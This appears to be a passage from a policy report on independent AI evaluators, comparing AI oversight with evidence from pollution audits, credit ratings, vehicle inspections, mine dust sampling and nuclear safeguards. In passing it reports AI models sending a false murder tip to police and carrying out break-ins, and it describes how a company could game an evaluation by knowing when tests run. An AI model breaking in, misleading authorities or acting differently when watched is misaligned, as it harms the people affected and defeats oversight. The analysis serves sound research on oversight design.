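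Incident databases can't show how common a harm is, because they depend so heavily on the news. Journalists are more likely to cover a famous company, a dramatic death or an event in a language they read. A victim also has to know that AI was involved and be willing to talk. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police would not have reached any database if Anthropic hadn't disclosed it. A company that discloses its own incidents may therefore look worse than one that doesn't.

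The databases also lack usage figures. Suppose one chatbot has 50 recorded incidents and 100 million users, and another has 10 incidents and 10 million users. The first looks five times as dangerous, but it has half as many incidents per user. If recorded incidents double in a year, that could reflect more harm, more users or more reporters assigned to cover AI.

### What outsiders can't see, and who can afford to look

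Testing from outside works best for behaviour that anyone can trigger. A researcher who sends the same 1,000 questions to a chatbot every week can detect a change in its answers without help from the company, but can't tell whether the company changed the model, its instructions or a filter. A classifier that only flags conversations for staff to read doesn't change the answers, so an outsider wouldn't notice if the company halved the classifier's sensitivity. Outsiders also can't test systems that a company uses only internally. Anthropic found its models' break-ins by searching internal records, which no outside tester could have done.

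Cost limits who can test even the parts of a system that outsiders can see. Adan and colleagues distinguish between deciding what to test and controlling the resources the test needs, such as computing power, funding and access to the model. In the 12 evaluation projects they studied, which focused on African languages, users or institutions, evaluators who controlled only the design had at most partial independence. Free credits from an AI company help with the cost, but the company can withdraw them. A foundation grant is safer for as long as it lasts.

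Government bodies face the same problem. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents by several countries' safety institutes, Kenya's institute wrote new tasks on fraud and impersonation and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and Britain led the main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record that Kenya ran any models itself. Testing in languages like Kiswahili can cost more for the same useful output, so the people with the most reason to check how a model handles their language may be the least able to pay for the tests.

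Public facilities could narrow that gap. The West Virginia team had a modest grant but could use California's official emissions laboratory, which gave it a trusted baseline for its road tests. A publicly funded AI laboratory could similarly give researchers computing power and secure access to models, while leaving them free to choose their questions and publish their findings.

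## Does choosing and paying the monitor change what it reports?

An auditor may lose its client if it reports a damning result about the company that hired it, whereas a researcher with a foundation grant can publish such a result and keep the grant. The best evidence on whether this risk changes what auditors report comes from fields outside AI where someone could check the auditors' findings afterwards.

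### The auditor's incentive

Suppose an auditor that cares only about money finds that its client has broken a rule. If it tells the truth, there is some chance b that it loses the client, which would cost it F in future fees. If it lies, there is some chance q that it pays a penalty P. The auditor gains by telling the truth only if:

q × P > b × F

If an auditor who reports truthfully has a 60% chance of losing $500,000 in fees, telling the truth costs the auditor $300,000 on average. If lying carries a 5% chance of a $1 million penalty, it costs $50,000 on average. The auditor is therefore $250,000 better off on average by lying, even though the penalty is twice the fees.

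Random assignment lowers the right-hand side. If an authority picks the auditor and the client can't dismiss it, b falls to about zero, and even a 5% chance of punishment is enough to make honest reporting the auditor's better option. The client could still offer a bribe, though, and any amount over $50,000 would compensate the auditor for the risk of punishment.

Back-checks raise the expected penalty for lying. Suppose another party rechecks one audit visit in five and always spots a false reading. An auditor who lies about one visit faces an expected penalty of $200,000, still less than the $300,000 at stake in fees. An auditor who lies about three visits in a year has a 49% chance of getting caught (1 − 0.8³), which raises the expected penalty to about $490,000. The auditor is then better off reporting honestly, even if the client can fire it. A client that can't fire the auditor would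 have to pay a bribe of nearly half a million dollars to get a false report.

### The Gujarat experiment

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a test of both reforms at once, run with the pollution regulator in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Since 1996 the state had required plants with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit. Each plant in the study hired and paid a private firm, which visited in three seasons of the year, measured air and water pollution, and reported to the plant and the regulator.

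Gujarat already had several safeguards of the kind people now propose for AI auditors. Audit teams had to be recertified every two years, a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the regulator could disqualify anyone who filed false reports. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, though a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Duflo and colleagues infer that auditors often skipped some measurements.

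The researchers drew up a list of 633 plants around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities, and randomly put half of them under a reformed system. They then removed plants from both groups that turned out not to need an audit. That left 473, of which 233 were in the reformed group and 240 stayed under the ordinary rules. The reform had four parts:

1. The researchers randomly assigned each plant an auditor, which it had to use.
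2. The auditor received a fixed fee of 45,000 rupees from a central pool.
3. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20% of the auditors' readings, typically about ten days after the audit.
4. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the worst quarter 35,000.

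Near the end of the second year, the colleges also rechecked a sample of plants under the ordinary system. The auditors of these plants had no warning that their work might be rechecked. The figures below cover all the pollutants in that round.

| | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Readings within the legal limit, according to back-checks | 56% | 62% |
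| Difference | 29 points | 5 points |

Under the ordinary system, 73% of auditors' readings for airborne particles fell between 75% and 100% of the limit. In the back-checks, only 19% fell in that range and 59% were above the limit. Auditors seem to have written down numbers that would pass without attracting attention. Plants knew when their auditor was coming, so some may have cleaned up for the day, but that can't explain the bunching. A plant that switched on its filters for the visit would produce low readings, but it would struggle to land just under the limit so often. The reform reduced the bunching, but auditors in the reformed group still put 39% of particle readings just under the limit, against 14% in the back-checks.

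Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time. The same firm was about 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as compliant at a plant in the reformed group than at one under the usual system, so the reform did not work only by attracting more honest firms. Picking reputable auditors may therefore not be enough if clients still hire them in the usual way.

Plants in the reformed group also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution themselves and found it 0.21 standard deviations lower in that group than in the ordinary group. Several very dirty plants in the ordinary group account for part of the difference, and capping the top 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11. The fall was mostly in water pollution and among the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This is probably because plants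 slightly over the limit had little to fear from an honest audit. The regulator threatened closure or cut off power in more than 70% of its actions against plants at over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of those against plants at less than one and a half times the limit.

### Why payment alone can't take the credit

Duflo and colleagues changed who chose the auditor, where the fee came from, how large it was and how often somebody checked the work, and later added a bonus for accuracy. They had too few plants to test each change separately, so the experiment doesn't show how much the auditors' reports would have changed if the only difference had been that the central pool paid them.

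Reported pollution in the reformed group rose by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, just as the bonus began, which suggests that paying for accuracy itself had an effect. But every auditor in the group became eligible for the bonus at the same time, so something else that changed that year could have contributed. There is also tentative evidence that auditors under the ordinary system became more accurate after a recent back-check at one of their plants. If that holds up, back-checks can help even where the client still pays the auditor.

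The higher fee probably did little by itself. It was about 21,000 rupees more than the usual price, but the researchers estimate that doing the work properly cost about 26,000 more. Without back-checks, an auditor could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing numbers.

The parts of the Gujarat reform also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency still helps auditors win business. If nobody checks the readings, a plant can make side payments to whichever auditor it gets. And if the fee doesn't cover the cost of measuring, even a randomly assigned auditor may not take the measurements. Anyone who cites Gujarat to support a pooled fund for AI assessors should therefore want the fund to pay for back-checks too.

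### Bond ratings before and after issuers paid

Credit ratings come closer to isolating the effect of payment. A rating grades how likely a borrower is to repay a bond, and the company that issues the bond wants a high grade so that it can borrow more cheaply. Standard & Poor's (S&P) charged investors for its ratings until 1974, when it began to charge issuers, as its rival Moody's already did. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compares S&P's ratings with Moody's ratings of the same bonds. S&P's ratings were lower than Moody's while investors paid for them, then rose after the switch until the two agencies' ratings no longer differed.

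S&P gave higher ratings only to bonds where its conflict of interest was greater, meaning those likely to bring in larger fees or those of lower credit quality. Issuers that pay might also share more information, which could justify a higher rating, but that doesn't obviously explain why the size of the fee should matter.

Credit ratings can be checked against later defaults, though slowly. Mählmann (2011), in *Is There a Relationship Benefit in Credit Ratings?*, found that firms with longer relationships with a rating agency had better ratings than otherwise similar firms, but did not default less often. The ratings advantage was larger among firms with more reason to pressure the agency or manipulate the information they gave it. Investors seem to have noticed, because they paid less for these firms' bonds than expected from the ratings alone.

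A rating agency's owners can matter as well as its clients. The investment firms Berkshire Hathaway and Davis Selected Advisors together held about 23.5% of Moody's from 2001 to 2010. Kedia, Rajgopal and Zhou (2015), in *Does it matter who owns Moody's?*, found that Moody's rated the bonds of companies in which the two firms had important investments more favourably than S&P did. The gap grew with the size and length of the investment.

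Some evidence points the other way. Progressive Policy Institute's *Credit Rating Agencies Sending a Clear Signal* (2020) argues that charging issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than charging investors or having the government sponsor ratings. Even among the mortgage securities at the centre of the 2008 crisis, higher-rated bonds defaulted less often over ten years. That shows that the agencies could rank bonds, but not that the grades were right. An agency that raised every grade by one step would produce the same ranking while making every bond look safer than it was. If an AI system is subject to a legal limit on harm, the amount of harm it causes matters more than how it ranks against other systems.

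A better objection is that investors can want inflated ratings too. Regulators often make financial firms hold more capital against bonds with low ratings, so an investor who wants a risky, high-paying bond benefits if an agency rates it as safe. Fazeli (2020), in *Conflict of Interests in Investor-paid Credit Ratings*, found that Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay, tended to upgrade bonds with higher yields. Having customers pay the monitor, instead of the company it measures, therefore helps only if the customers want accurate results. A hospital probably wants to know whether its sepsis software works, but an employer might prefer not to learn that its hiring program discriminates, particularly if a clean audit would help it in court.

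### Car inspections and factory audits

Drivers want vehicle emission tests to be lenient, since they need a pass and other people breathe the exhaust. Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel (2013), in *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, studied 28 million tests at more than 11,000 private facilities in the United States. Facilities with more local competitors passed a considerably higher share of cars. They were also more likely to lose the customers whose cars they failed, which is the b in the formula above. The study was observational, but its findings count against proposals that rely on competition between licensed AI verifiers to raise standards while developers choose among them.

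Inspectors can sometimes pass a car without falsifying a number. Pierce and Snyder, in *Discretion and Manipulation by Experts*, describe how one might retest a borderline car until it appears to pass. AI evaluators could easily do the same, because a model's answers vary from one run to the next. Suppose a chatbot has a 30% chance of passing a safety test on any one run. An evaluator who runs the test five times and reports the best result will report a pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), even though each run is genuine. Readers therefore need to know how many runs there were. Public testing is an alternative, and Pierce and Snyder counted 11 states that test cars in state-run facilities, against 27 that leave the work to competing private firms.

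Clothing and electronics brands often have private auditors inspect their suppliers' factories for dangerous or illegal working conditions. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit, when an individual auditor had inspected the factory before, and when the team had less training or experience. Factories that pay for their own audits may differ from the rest in other ways, so the comparison is weaker than a randomised one. Still, the results support rotating individual auditors, and they suggest that changing who pays won't make up for a lack of training or experience.

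### Who pays AI evaluators in 2026

METR, an AI evaluator that has worked with most of the leading developers, relies on donations. Its first large institutional grant was about $17 million, according to METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024). In August 2026 it announced about $71 million in commitments over the previous six months, compared with total contributions of $13.6 million in 2024 (CNBC, 2026). It also has a small contract with the EU's AI Office, and Britain's AI Security Institute is among its supporters.

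METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, and OpenAI paid it nothing for investigating the Hugging Face attack. METR has also tightened its rules on gifts from individuals. Its founder, Beth Barnes, said in a forum post, *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI labs, as long as they were not senior decision-makers and such gifts made up less than half of its funding. METR's current donation page, *Why donate?*, rules out gifts made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier AI companies.

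So the fees in the formula are zero for METR, but it still depends on companies for access to unreleased models and a lot of free computing. NPR reported that METR has disclosed both as incentives to stay on cordial terms with the companies. A company can also weaken an evaluation it has agreed to by allowing too little time. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' knowledge of biology, agreed to evaluate OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and got four. According to AEF-1, the evaluators' own standard, at least 20 are often necessary.

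Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, takes the opposite view on payment and generally asks the organisations it works for to pay a fair market price. According to Apollo's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025), it refuses fees that depend on the outcome, takes no separate grants or investments from organisations it evaluates, and keeps staff off an evaluation if they have a financial interest in the company. These rules are sensible, but a fixed fee protects the evaluator's independence only on the current job, because the client can pay in full for an unwelcome report and hire somebody else next time. Illinois's ban on fees that depend on the findings has the same weakness.

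Large consultancies can have more to lose than the audit fee if they also do other business with the company they evaluate. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that it would pay for staff from Faculty, an AI business owned by the consultancy Accenture, to work inside Anthropic as evaluators. Accenture also has a separate deal to promote Anthropic's products to businesses, and NPR found that neither company's press release had acknowledged this as a potential conflict. If that deal were worth $50 million to Accenture, a 1% chance of losing it would weigh as much as the certain loss of a $500,000 fee. Anthropic acknowledges that there is no settled system for funding independent evaluation, and says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term.

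Other evaluators rely on investors. Vals AI, a for-profit firm that builds tests for industries that use AI, announced a $40 million funding round in August 2026. The evidence from Moody's suggests that owners' other investments can affect ratings, so readers of such a firm's results have reason to ask who its investors are and what else they own.

A company can also pay for the test itself. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems introduced by the research group Epoch AI in November 2024. Epoch had signed an agreement not to reveal the funding until OpenAI announced its o3 model, which scored 25.2% when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*, OpenAI had access to many of the problems and solutions before the announcement. It had promised verbally not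 to train on them, and Epoch kept some problems back for independent testing. None of this shows that the score was false, but readers and many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had no way of knowing that OpenAI had paid for the test and had access to many of the answers.

### Donors with shares and staff who change sides

An evaluator that refuses company money can still have a financial tie to a company it assesses, because a donor may own part of that company. In September 2026 the writer Kevin Bass alleged that Anthropic shares belonging to Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, help fund Good Ventures and Coefficient Giving, two philanthropic organisations that support METR. Protos' *Viral report alleges Anthropic’s AI safety watchdog conflicted* repeated the claim without checking it. Forbes had reported that Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved an Anthropic stake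 into a nonprofit in early 2025, and it later put the stake at no more than 0.8% of the company. At Anthropic's May 2026 valuation, a 0.8% stake would be worth over $7 billion.

Moskovitz says the shares are entirely in the couple's foundation and bring them no personal benefit. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, says his organisation did not receive the shares. METR's public list of supporters names neither Coefficient Giving nor Good Ventures, but the list isn't complete.

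Even if the money took that route, a donor would put less pressure on METR than a client would. A donor with Anthropic shares might lose money if METR published a damaging report, but Anthropic couldn't order the donor to stop giving. Moody's is an imperfect parallel, because its two large shareholders owned part of the agency, and nobody owns a nonprofit. The most important factor is how much of its budget METR would lose if one donor left. METR could answer much of the criticism by publishing each major donor's share of its funding and any stake the donor holds in a company METR assesses.

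Staff ties are easier to document. Barnes worked at OpenAI and DeepMind before founding METR. According to Xataka's *Qué es y quién está detrás de METR*, Joe Benton recently joined METR from Anthropic and Josh Engels from DeepMind. METR has disclosed that it shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and that some people on one of its evaluations had close personal relationships with company employees.

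Moving from a company to an evaluator creates different problems from moving the other way. Someone who has left a company may still have friends there, own shares in it or resent it, though time and selling the shares can reduce some of these conflicts. An evaluator who hopes to join the company has a future salary at stake, much as an auditor has future fees at stake. The gaps in AEF-1's conflict questions show that evaluators' disclosure forms can miss both kinds of conflict.

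Banning former employees altogether would worsen the shortage of experts. Barnes has said that METR already struggles to hire enough researchers despite its fundraising, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. A rule against negotiating for a job with a company while assessing it would exclude far fewer people and address the more worrying incentive.

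### How far the evidence applies to AI

Nobody has randomly assigned payment arrangements to AI evaluators and then rechecked their reports, so the argument that choosing and paying the monitor affects its reports relies on comparison with other fields. The comparison applies most directly to audits like those Illinois will require from 2028. The developer will choose and pay the auditor and will probably want a favourable report, while much of the harm from a lenient one could fall on other people. Pollution audits and car inspections shared these features, and in both fields customers' ability to switch auditors or inspectors was associated with more lenient results.

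The size of the effect in Gujarat is a poor guide to what to expect among AI evaluators. Auditors in Gujarat often charged less than the cost of the measurements, and the regulator barely read their reports. AI evaluators are few and well known, and many publish their methods, so getting caught in a lie could end an organisation. Duflo and colleagues think reputation works better in concentrated markets like this one, but they add that reporting in very concentrated US markets has not stayed reliable without regulatory oversight. Auditors can also be biased without lying. Duflo and colleagues cite work by the psychologist Max Bazerman and colleagues suggesting that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try. At an organisation like METR, this kind of bias seems more likely than fabrication.

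The evidence about fees has little bearing on evaluators funded by donations, for whom access is the more relevant comparison. Gujarat's regulator could close a plant that failed to submit an audit. Even so, more than a quarter of the plants in the study submitted none in the first year, and there are signs that the dirtiest plants under the ordinary system were among them. The developers in METR's 2026 risk assessment faced no such threat and could withdraw without anyone knowing.

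Frontier developers would also need less frequent random assignment, because an auditor needs time to learn their systems. For settings like this, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year. A three-year term that the developer couldn't cut short would keep most of the benefit, since the auditor's income would not depend on pleasing the developer.

The fall in pollution may be the hardest result to reproduce for AI systems. The worst plants cleaned up because the regulator was likely to punish them once it knew how much they polluted. If no authority acts on a high rate of harmful conversations, a more accurate count might affect only the company's reputation.

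There are too few frontier developers for a trial like Gujarat's to give a clear answer. A regulator that oversaw several hundred hiring programs could run one, and with enough programs it could test central payment and back-checks separately. But the back-checks would need more cooperation than in Gujarat, where college staff could take their own sample from a plant's chimney or waste pipe. Anyone rechecking the audit of a hiring program would need the same version of the software and the records of the applicants it had ranked.

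## Does it matter who holds the instruments? Evidence from pollution, mines and arms control

In Gujarat, college staff could catch a false reading because they brought their own equipment to the chimney. Regulators can't do that every day at every site, so they often rely on equipment run by the party being measured. Researchers can use air monitoring to test whether control of the equipment matters, separately from who gets paid, because satellites provide a rough second measurement that nobody on the ground can alter.

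### China's air monitors before and after automation

Until about 2013, local environmental bureaus in China collected readings from their cities' air monitors and passed them to the central government, which didn't validate them. Local officials' promotion depended partly on those readings. A bureau could leave out the dirtiest hours or write down a lower number. Public doubts grew after 2008, when the US embassy in Beijing began publishing its own hourly readings, which were typically higher than the official ones.

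The central government then had stations send their readings to it in real time. Software compared each station's readings with those of its neighbours and raised an alert if they were inconsistent. *Can Technology Solve the Principal-Agent Problem?* (Greenstone, He and colleagues, 2022) compared reported PM10 (particles up to 10 micrometres across) just before and after this switch in each city, using data from 654 stations in 123 cities. There is no reason for actual pollution to jump on an administrative date, so a jump in the readings suggests that the earlier ones were too low.

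Reported PM10 rose by about 35 micrograms per cubic metre as soon as the switch happened, equal to 35% of the average after it. The PM10 sensors and measurement method had not changed, and satellite estimates of haze showed no jump.

Cities could switch early, so some might have picked a clean season to hide past under-reporting. But among the 84 cities that switched on the official deadline, the jump was even larger, at 57 micrograms. The new system also required more hours of data per day, but Greenstone and colleagues found that this alone couldn't explain the result. The pattern across pollutants also points to deliberate under-reporting. PM10 determined a city's official pollution score more than 90% of the time, and it rose far more than nitrogen dioxide (6%) or sulphur dioxide (no clear change). Of the 74 cities with enough data to test separately, 33 had a clear jump, and under-reporting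 was worse in poorer and dirtier cities.

After the switch, local bureaus still looked after the stations, but readings no longer passed through the bureaus before reaching the central government. So control of the readings mattered even though the sensors and the people running them were largely the same.

Local officials could still interfere with the air that reached the sensor. They sprayed water near stations, and in Xi'an they stuffed cotton or gauze into the samplers. So in 2016 the central government handed the stations to six private firms, which it chose by tender and paid directly. Fisman, Wang and Ye (2026) found in *Strategic Capture of Monitors* that cities responded by giving those firms other work, mostly extra monitoring for the city's own use. After the reform, the chance that a city signed a contract with its assigned monitor in a given quarter rose by 16.6 percentage points,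 from a base of 12.5%. The increase came from cities whose leaders were young enough to be promoted.

After such a contract, reported PM2.5 (finer particles) fell by 6% while satellite measures didn't change, according to slides for a talk on *Strategic Capture of Monitors*. Local officials also took less action against polluters within 15 kilometres of a station. Fisman and colleagues estimate, very roughly, that the contracts undid 65% to 130% of the reform's benefit in these cities. Cities chose whether to sign, so the comparison is less reliable than a randomised one. Still, the central government had taken over selection, basic pay and the instrument, but left the firms free to do other business with the cities they measured. Accenture's separate deal with Anthropic raises the same concern about evaluators of AI.

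### Pollution on unmonitored days in the United States

A party being measured can also distort the results of an accurate instrument if it knows when the instrument will run. Many American air monitors collect particles on a filter that someone has to take to a laboratory. To save money, EPA lets some sites measure only one day in six, and it publishes the dates a year ahead. By an old EPA estimate, a site on this schedule cost about $21,000 a year to run, compared with $41,000 for daily measurement.

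*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used satellite data from 2001 to 2013 to compare monitored and unmonitored days around 1,193 sites that measured pollution one day in six. Particle pollution was 1.6% higher on unmonitored days. The gap exceeded 7% when the county's pollution in the previous month had been above the annual limit. When one of these sites closed, the gap there disappeared. There was no gap around sites that measured every day, and no statistically significant gap around sites that measured one day in three.

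A 7% gap could let a county pass when it should have failed. If the gap lasted all year and was the same in ground readings as in the satellite's, a county that reported an average of 14.5 micrograms would really have had about 15.3, above the limit of 15 at the time.

Zou suspects that local governments played a part, because individual factories would struggle to coordinate. On monitored days, cities were about 10% more likely to issue a public air-quality warning, which urges people to drive less and save energy. This increase accounts for only about 100 of the 6,232 warnings in the data, so warnings can't be the whole explanation. Mitchell Williams' *Evaluation of the EPA's Oversight of State and Local Ambient Air Monitoring* describes how the EPA's inspector general has since taken up the "pollution gap".

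This gap could arise without anyone falsifying a reading or tampering with a monitor. Volkswagen's software exploited the same weakness, and an AI company could too if it knew when an evaluator would test its chatbot.

### Monitors that stop when pollution rises

State and local governments run the monitors used to determine whether their own counties meet federal air standards. EPA typically lets each monitor miss up to a quarter of its scheduled readings, and it ignores the gaps when it calculates the average. Suppose a monitor records 12 micrograms per cubic meter on 80 days of a 90-day quarter and misses the other ten days, when the level is 40. The official average would be 12, even though the true average was 15.1.

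Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, looked for pollution monitors that stopped at convenient times. Their first example, on the roof of a firehouse in Jersey City, was out of action for 13 days in September 2013, around the time that political aides deliberately caused huge traffic jams by closing lanes to a nearby bridge. The EPA blamed a malfunction. The monitor had stopped three days before the lanes closed, which is at least as consistent with a malfunction as with a deliberate shutdown.

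The Jersey City monitor's longer record is more suspicious. Local agencies forecast pollution and alert the public when they expect a bad day. The monitor usually delivered 88% of its scheduled readings, but that share fell by 10 percentage points in the periods surrounding 21 alerts between 2007 and 2014, and by about 28 points on the day of the alert. To test whether chance could explain this, Mu and colleagues moved the alerts to random dates 5,000 times. A change that large appeared in only 1.4% of the trials.

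They then ran the test on 1,359 monitors in 167 counties and flagged 11.7% of them. Chance alone would flag about 5%, so many of the flags are probably false positives. But the flagged monitors clustered in certain places, including the Phoenix area, where 23 of the 86 tested were flagged. A monitor was also about 56% more likely to be flagged if its county was violating federal standards.

When Mu and colleagues took the findings to EPA, officials suggested that agencies might be taking monitors offline for maintenance ahead of a polluted spell. Some agencies may be doing this, but it doesn't explain the link with violations very well. Whatever the motive, the record understates pollution. Estimates from neighbouring monitors imply that particle levels exceeded 15 micrograms on about 23% of the flagged monitors' missing days. The officials also tended to worry less about governments monitoring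 themselves than about companies doing so, and EPA's rules for companies are much stricter.

### Power plants that measure themselves

American power plants are the best evidence that owners can sometimes be trusted with the instrument. Since the 1990s, owners of most large fossil-fuel plants have run continuous emission monitors in their own chimneys. Under the Acid Rain Program, a plant needs one allowance for each ton of sulphur dioxide it emits and can buy or sell allowances, so its owner gains financially from a low reading. Schreifels (2012), in *Emission monitoring, reporting, and verification (MRV) for U.S. cap and trade programs*, explains that such a market needs a complete record of every plant's emissions.

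Schakenbach, Vollaro and Forte (2006), in *Fundamentals of Successful Monitoring, Reporting, and Verification under a Cap-and-Trade Program*, describe how EPA obtained one. Each rule makes a particular kind of cheating harder:

1. **Calibration.** The owner regularly feeds the monitor gas of a known concentration and checks the reading. This catches a sensor that has drifted or that somebody has set too low.
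2. **Accuracy tests.** Once or twice a year, testers put a second set of instruments in the chimney and compare the results. A leak that dilutes the sample would show up here, even if the sensor reads the calibration gas correctly. A plant whose monitor is within 7.5% needs only one test a year, which rewards good maintenance.
3. **Bias correction.** If the plant's monitor reads systematically low against the second set, the owner must multiply its later readings by a correction factor. An owner therefore gains nothing by keeping a monitor that reads a little low but still passes.
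4. **Substitute values.** The owner must fill in every operating hour that lacks a valid reading, and the fill-in values get higher as gaps become more common. This removes the benefit of switching off during dirty hours.
5. **Electronic reports.** Every quarter the owner sends EPA the hourly data in a standard format. Software looks for figures that don't fit together, such as fuel use that doesn't match electricity output, so an owner who invents one series has to invent the others consistently.
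6. **Audits.** EPA selects some plants for inspection because of odd data and others at random. It gives owners the software for basic checks but keeps some of its other audit tools to itself, so they can't tune their figures to pass.
7. **Automatic penalties.** A plant that emits more than its allowances cover owes a fixed sum per ton, with little room to bargain or delay. In 2004 the owners of four units paid about $1.4 million for 465 excess tons. Allowances would have cost them $139,500.

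The bias correction uses a simple formula:

correction factor = 1 + (average shortfall ÷ average reading of the plant's monitor)

If the test instruments average 100 and the plant's monitor averages 95, the factor is 1 + 5/95, or about 1.05. A monitor that reads high gets no matching reduction, so the owner has a reason to fix errors in either direction.

Substitute values matter most for the problem that Mu and colleagues found. When a sulphur dioxide monitor has worked less than 90% of the time, the owner must fill a gap with the highest value from the previous 720 hours. Below 80%, the owner must use the highest concentration that the plant could produce. If a rule like this applied to the city monitor in the earlier example, and its highest recent reading was 45, the ten missing days would count as 45 each. The average would be 15.7, higher than the true 15.1. eCFR's *Missing Data Substitution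 Procedures* shows that the duty to supply these values remains in force. Later trading programmes have adopted the same monitoring rules, according to EPA's *Part 75 Emissions Monitoring Technical Questions and Answers* (2025).

Schakenbach and colleagues report that over 99% of plants complied overall, and that EPA needed only nine enforcement cases about monitoring in ten years. They worked for EPA, and a plant that cheated without being caught would count as compliant, so these figures don't prove that the readings were true. The accuracy tests are better evidence because they compare two instruments in the same chimney. The results differed by 2.5% or less on average. The owners bought and ran the monitors, but they couldn't decide how to test them, what a gap meant or which data to send.

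### Coal-mine dust samples

Self-monitoring worked much less well in American coal mines. From the early 1970s, federal law limited the fine dust that causes black lung disease to 2 milligrams per cubic metre of air, and mine operators took many of the samples used to check compliance. A miner wore a small pump that drew air through a filter during a shift. The operator then sent the filter to the federal agency that is now the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA), which weighed it. For the dustiest jobs, operators typically had to sample five shifts every two months.

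Although the government weighed the filters, the mine operator controlled the air that went through them. Supervisors could hang a pump in clean air, cover its inlet, switch it off early or slow production on the day of sampling. Someone could also blow dust off the filter before mailing it. The Louisville *Courier-Journal* interviewed more than 200 current and former miners for a 1998 investigation, and they described such cheating as routine.

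In 1989, MSHA staff noticed that some filters had a pale patch in the middle, as if air had gone through them backwards. In 1991 Peabody Coal pleaded guilty to tampering with samples, and the Labor Department accused hundreds of operators of tampering with about 4,700 filters from more than 800 mines. Most of the department's case failed. The operators argued that knocking the filter casing or stepping on the hose could leave the same mark. An administrative judge found that the department hadn't proved deliberate tampering, and a federal appeals court upheld the result in 1998. The casing wasn't designed to show whether anyone had interfered with it, so investigators had to argue years later about what had caused the marks.

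Miners' chest X-rays provided a second measurement. In 2018 federal researchers reported black lung in about one in five central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years' experience. The X-rays don't prove fraud, since silica dust and longer shifts also contributed and the legal dust limit may have been too high. But they show that decades of mostly compliant dust samples should have given little reassurance.

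MSHA tightened the rules in 2014, and since 2016 operators have had to use a continuous monitor for the dustiest jobs. It weighs the dust during the shift, shows the miner the result and stores a record, which the operator must send to MSHA within 24 hours. The device must prevent or reveal any changes to how it measures and reports. A sample counts only if production is at least 80% of its recent average, up from 50%. Operators still do much of the sampling, however, and could hang the monitor in clean air. In 2018 prosecutors charged eight former supervisors and safety officials of a Kentucky company, Armstrong Coal, over samples that mostly predated the new device. They alleged that staff had moved sampling pumps out of the dust and invented results, and some of the accused later pleaded guilty.

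Power plants were easier to supervise than mines largely because of how the measurements were taken, rather than because of the owners' honesty. A chimney monitor stays in one place and runs every hour, and fuel records give a rough idea of what it should read. The dust pumps used in mines were portable and ran on a handful of shifts, and MSHA had no other figure to compare with each sample.

### Seals and shared equipment at nuclear sites

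Arms-control inspectors assume that the host may cheat and has the resources of a state. Countries that have given up nuclear weapons under the Non-Proliferation Treaty measure their own nuclear material and report it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The agency checks those reports with its own measurements, but its inspectors can't watch every container, so they use seals that show whether one was opened while they were away.

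To apply a traditional IAEA seal, an inspector threads a wire through the container's lid and closes the ends inside a small metal cap. The inside of the cap carries a unique pattern of scratches, which the agency has photographed. On a later visit the inspector removes the seal and sends it to headquarters in Vienna, where staff compare the pattern with the photograph. The host can easily cut the wire but can't easily replace the cap with an identical one. If the seal is intact, the inspector doesn't have to measure the contents again. Newer seals use optical fibre, and some record the time of each opening.

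The plant's operator and the agency often need the same measurements, and they can share one set of detectors because installing two in a radioactive area would be expensive. Typically, the detector's signal splits before it reaches the operator's computer. One branch serves the plant, and the other goes to a recorder in a sealed cabinet that only the agency can open. The agency tests the detector itself and digitally signs its own data, so that it can reach an independent conclusion even if the operator owns the building, supplies the power and paid for the detector.

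These methods reveal interference, but they don't prevent it. In December 2002 North Korea broke the agency's seals, disabled its cameras and expelled its inspectors. The interference was obvious at once, unlike the tampering with coal-dust filters. Access to recordings matters as much as the cameras. In 2021 Iran let some of the agency's cameras keep running but withheld the recordings, and in June 2022 it removed 27 cameras. The agency later said it could no longer reconstruct how many centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, Iran had made. Seals also protect only what a country declares. Before 1991 Iraq worked on a bomb in secret while inspectors checked its declared material. Anthropic's overlooked test runs left a similar gap by accident.

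### The nuclear test-ban network

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and hasn't entered into force, but most of its monitoring network is running. The plan is for 321 stations and 16 laboratories. Some stations monitor the ground, the oceans and the air for explosions, and others collect radioactive particles and gases. The countries that host the stations own and operate them.

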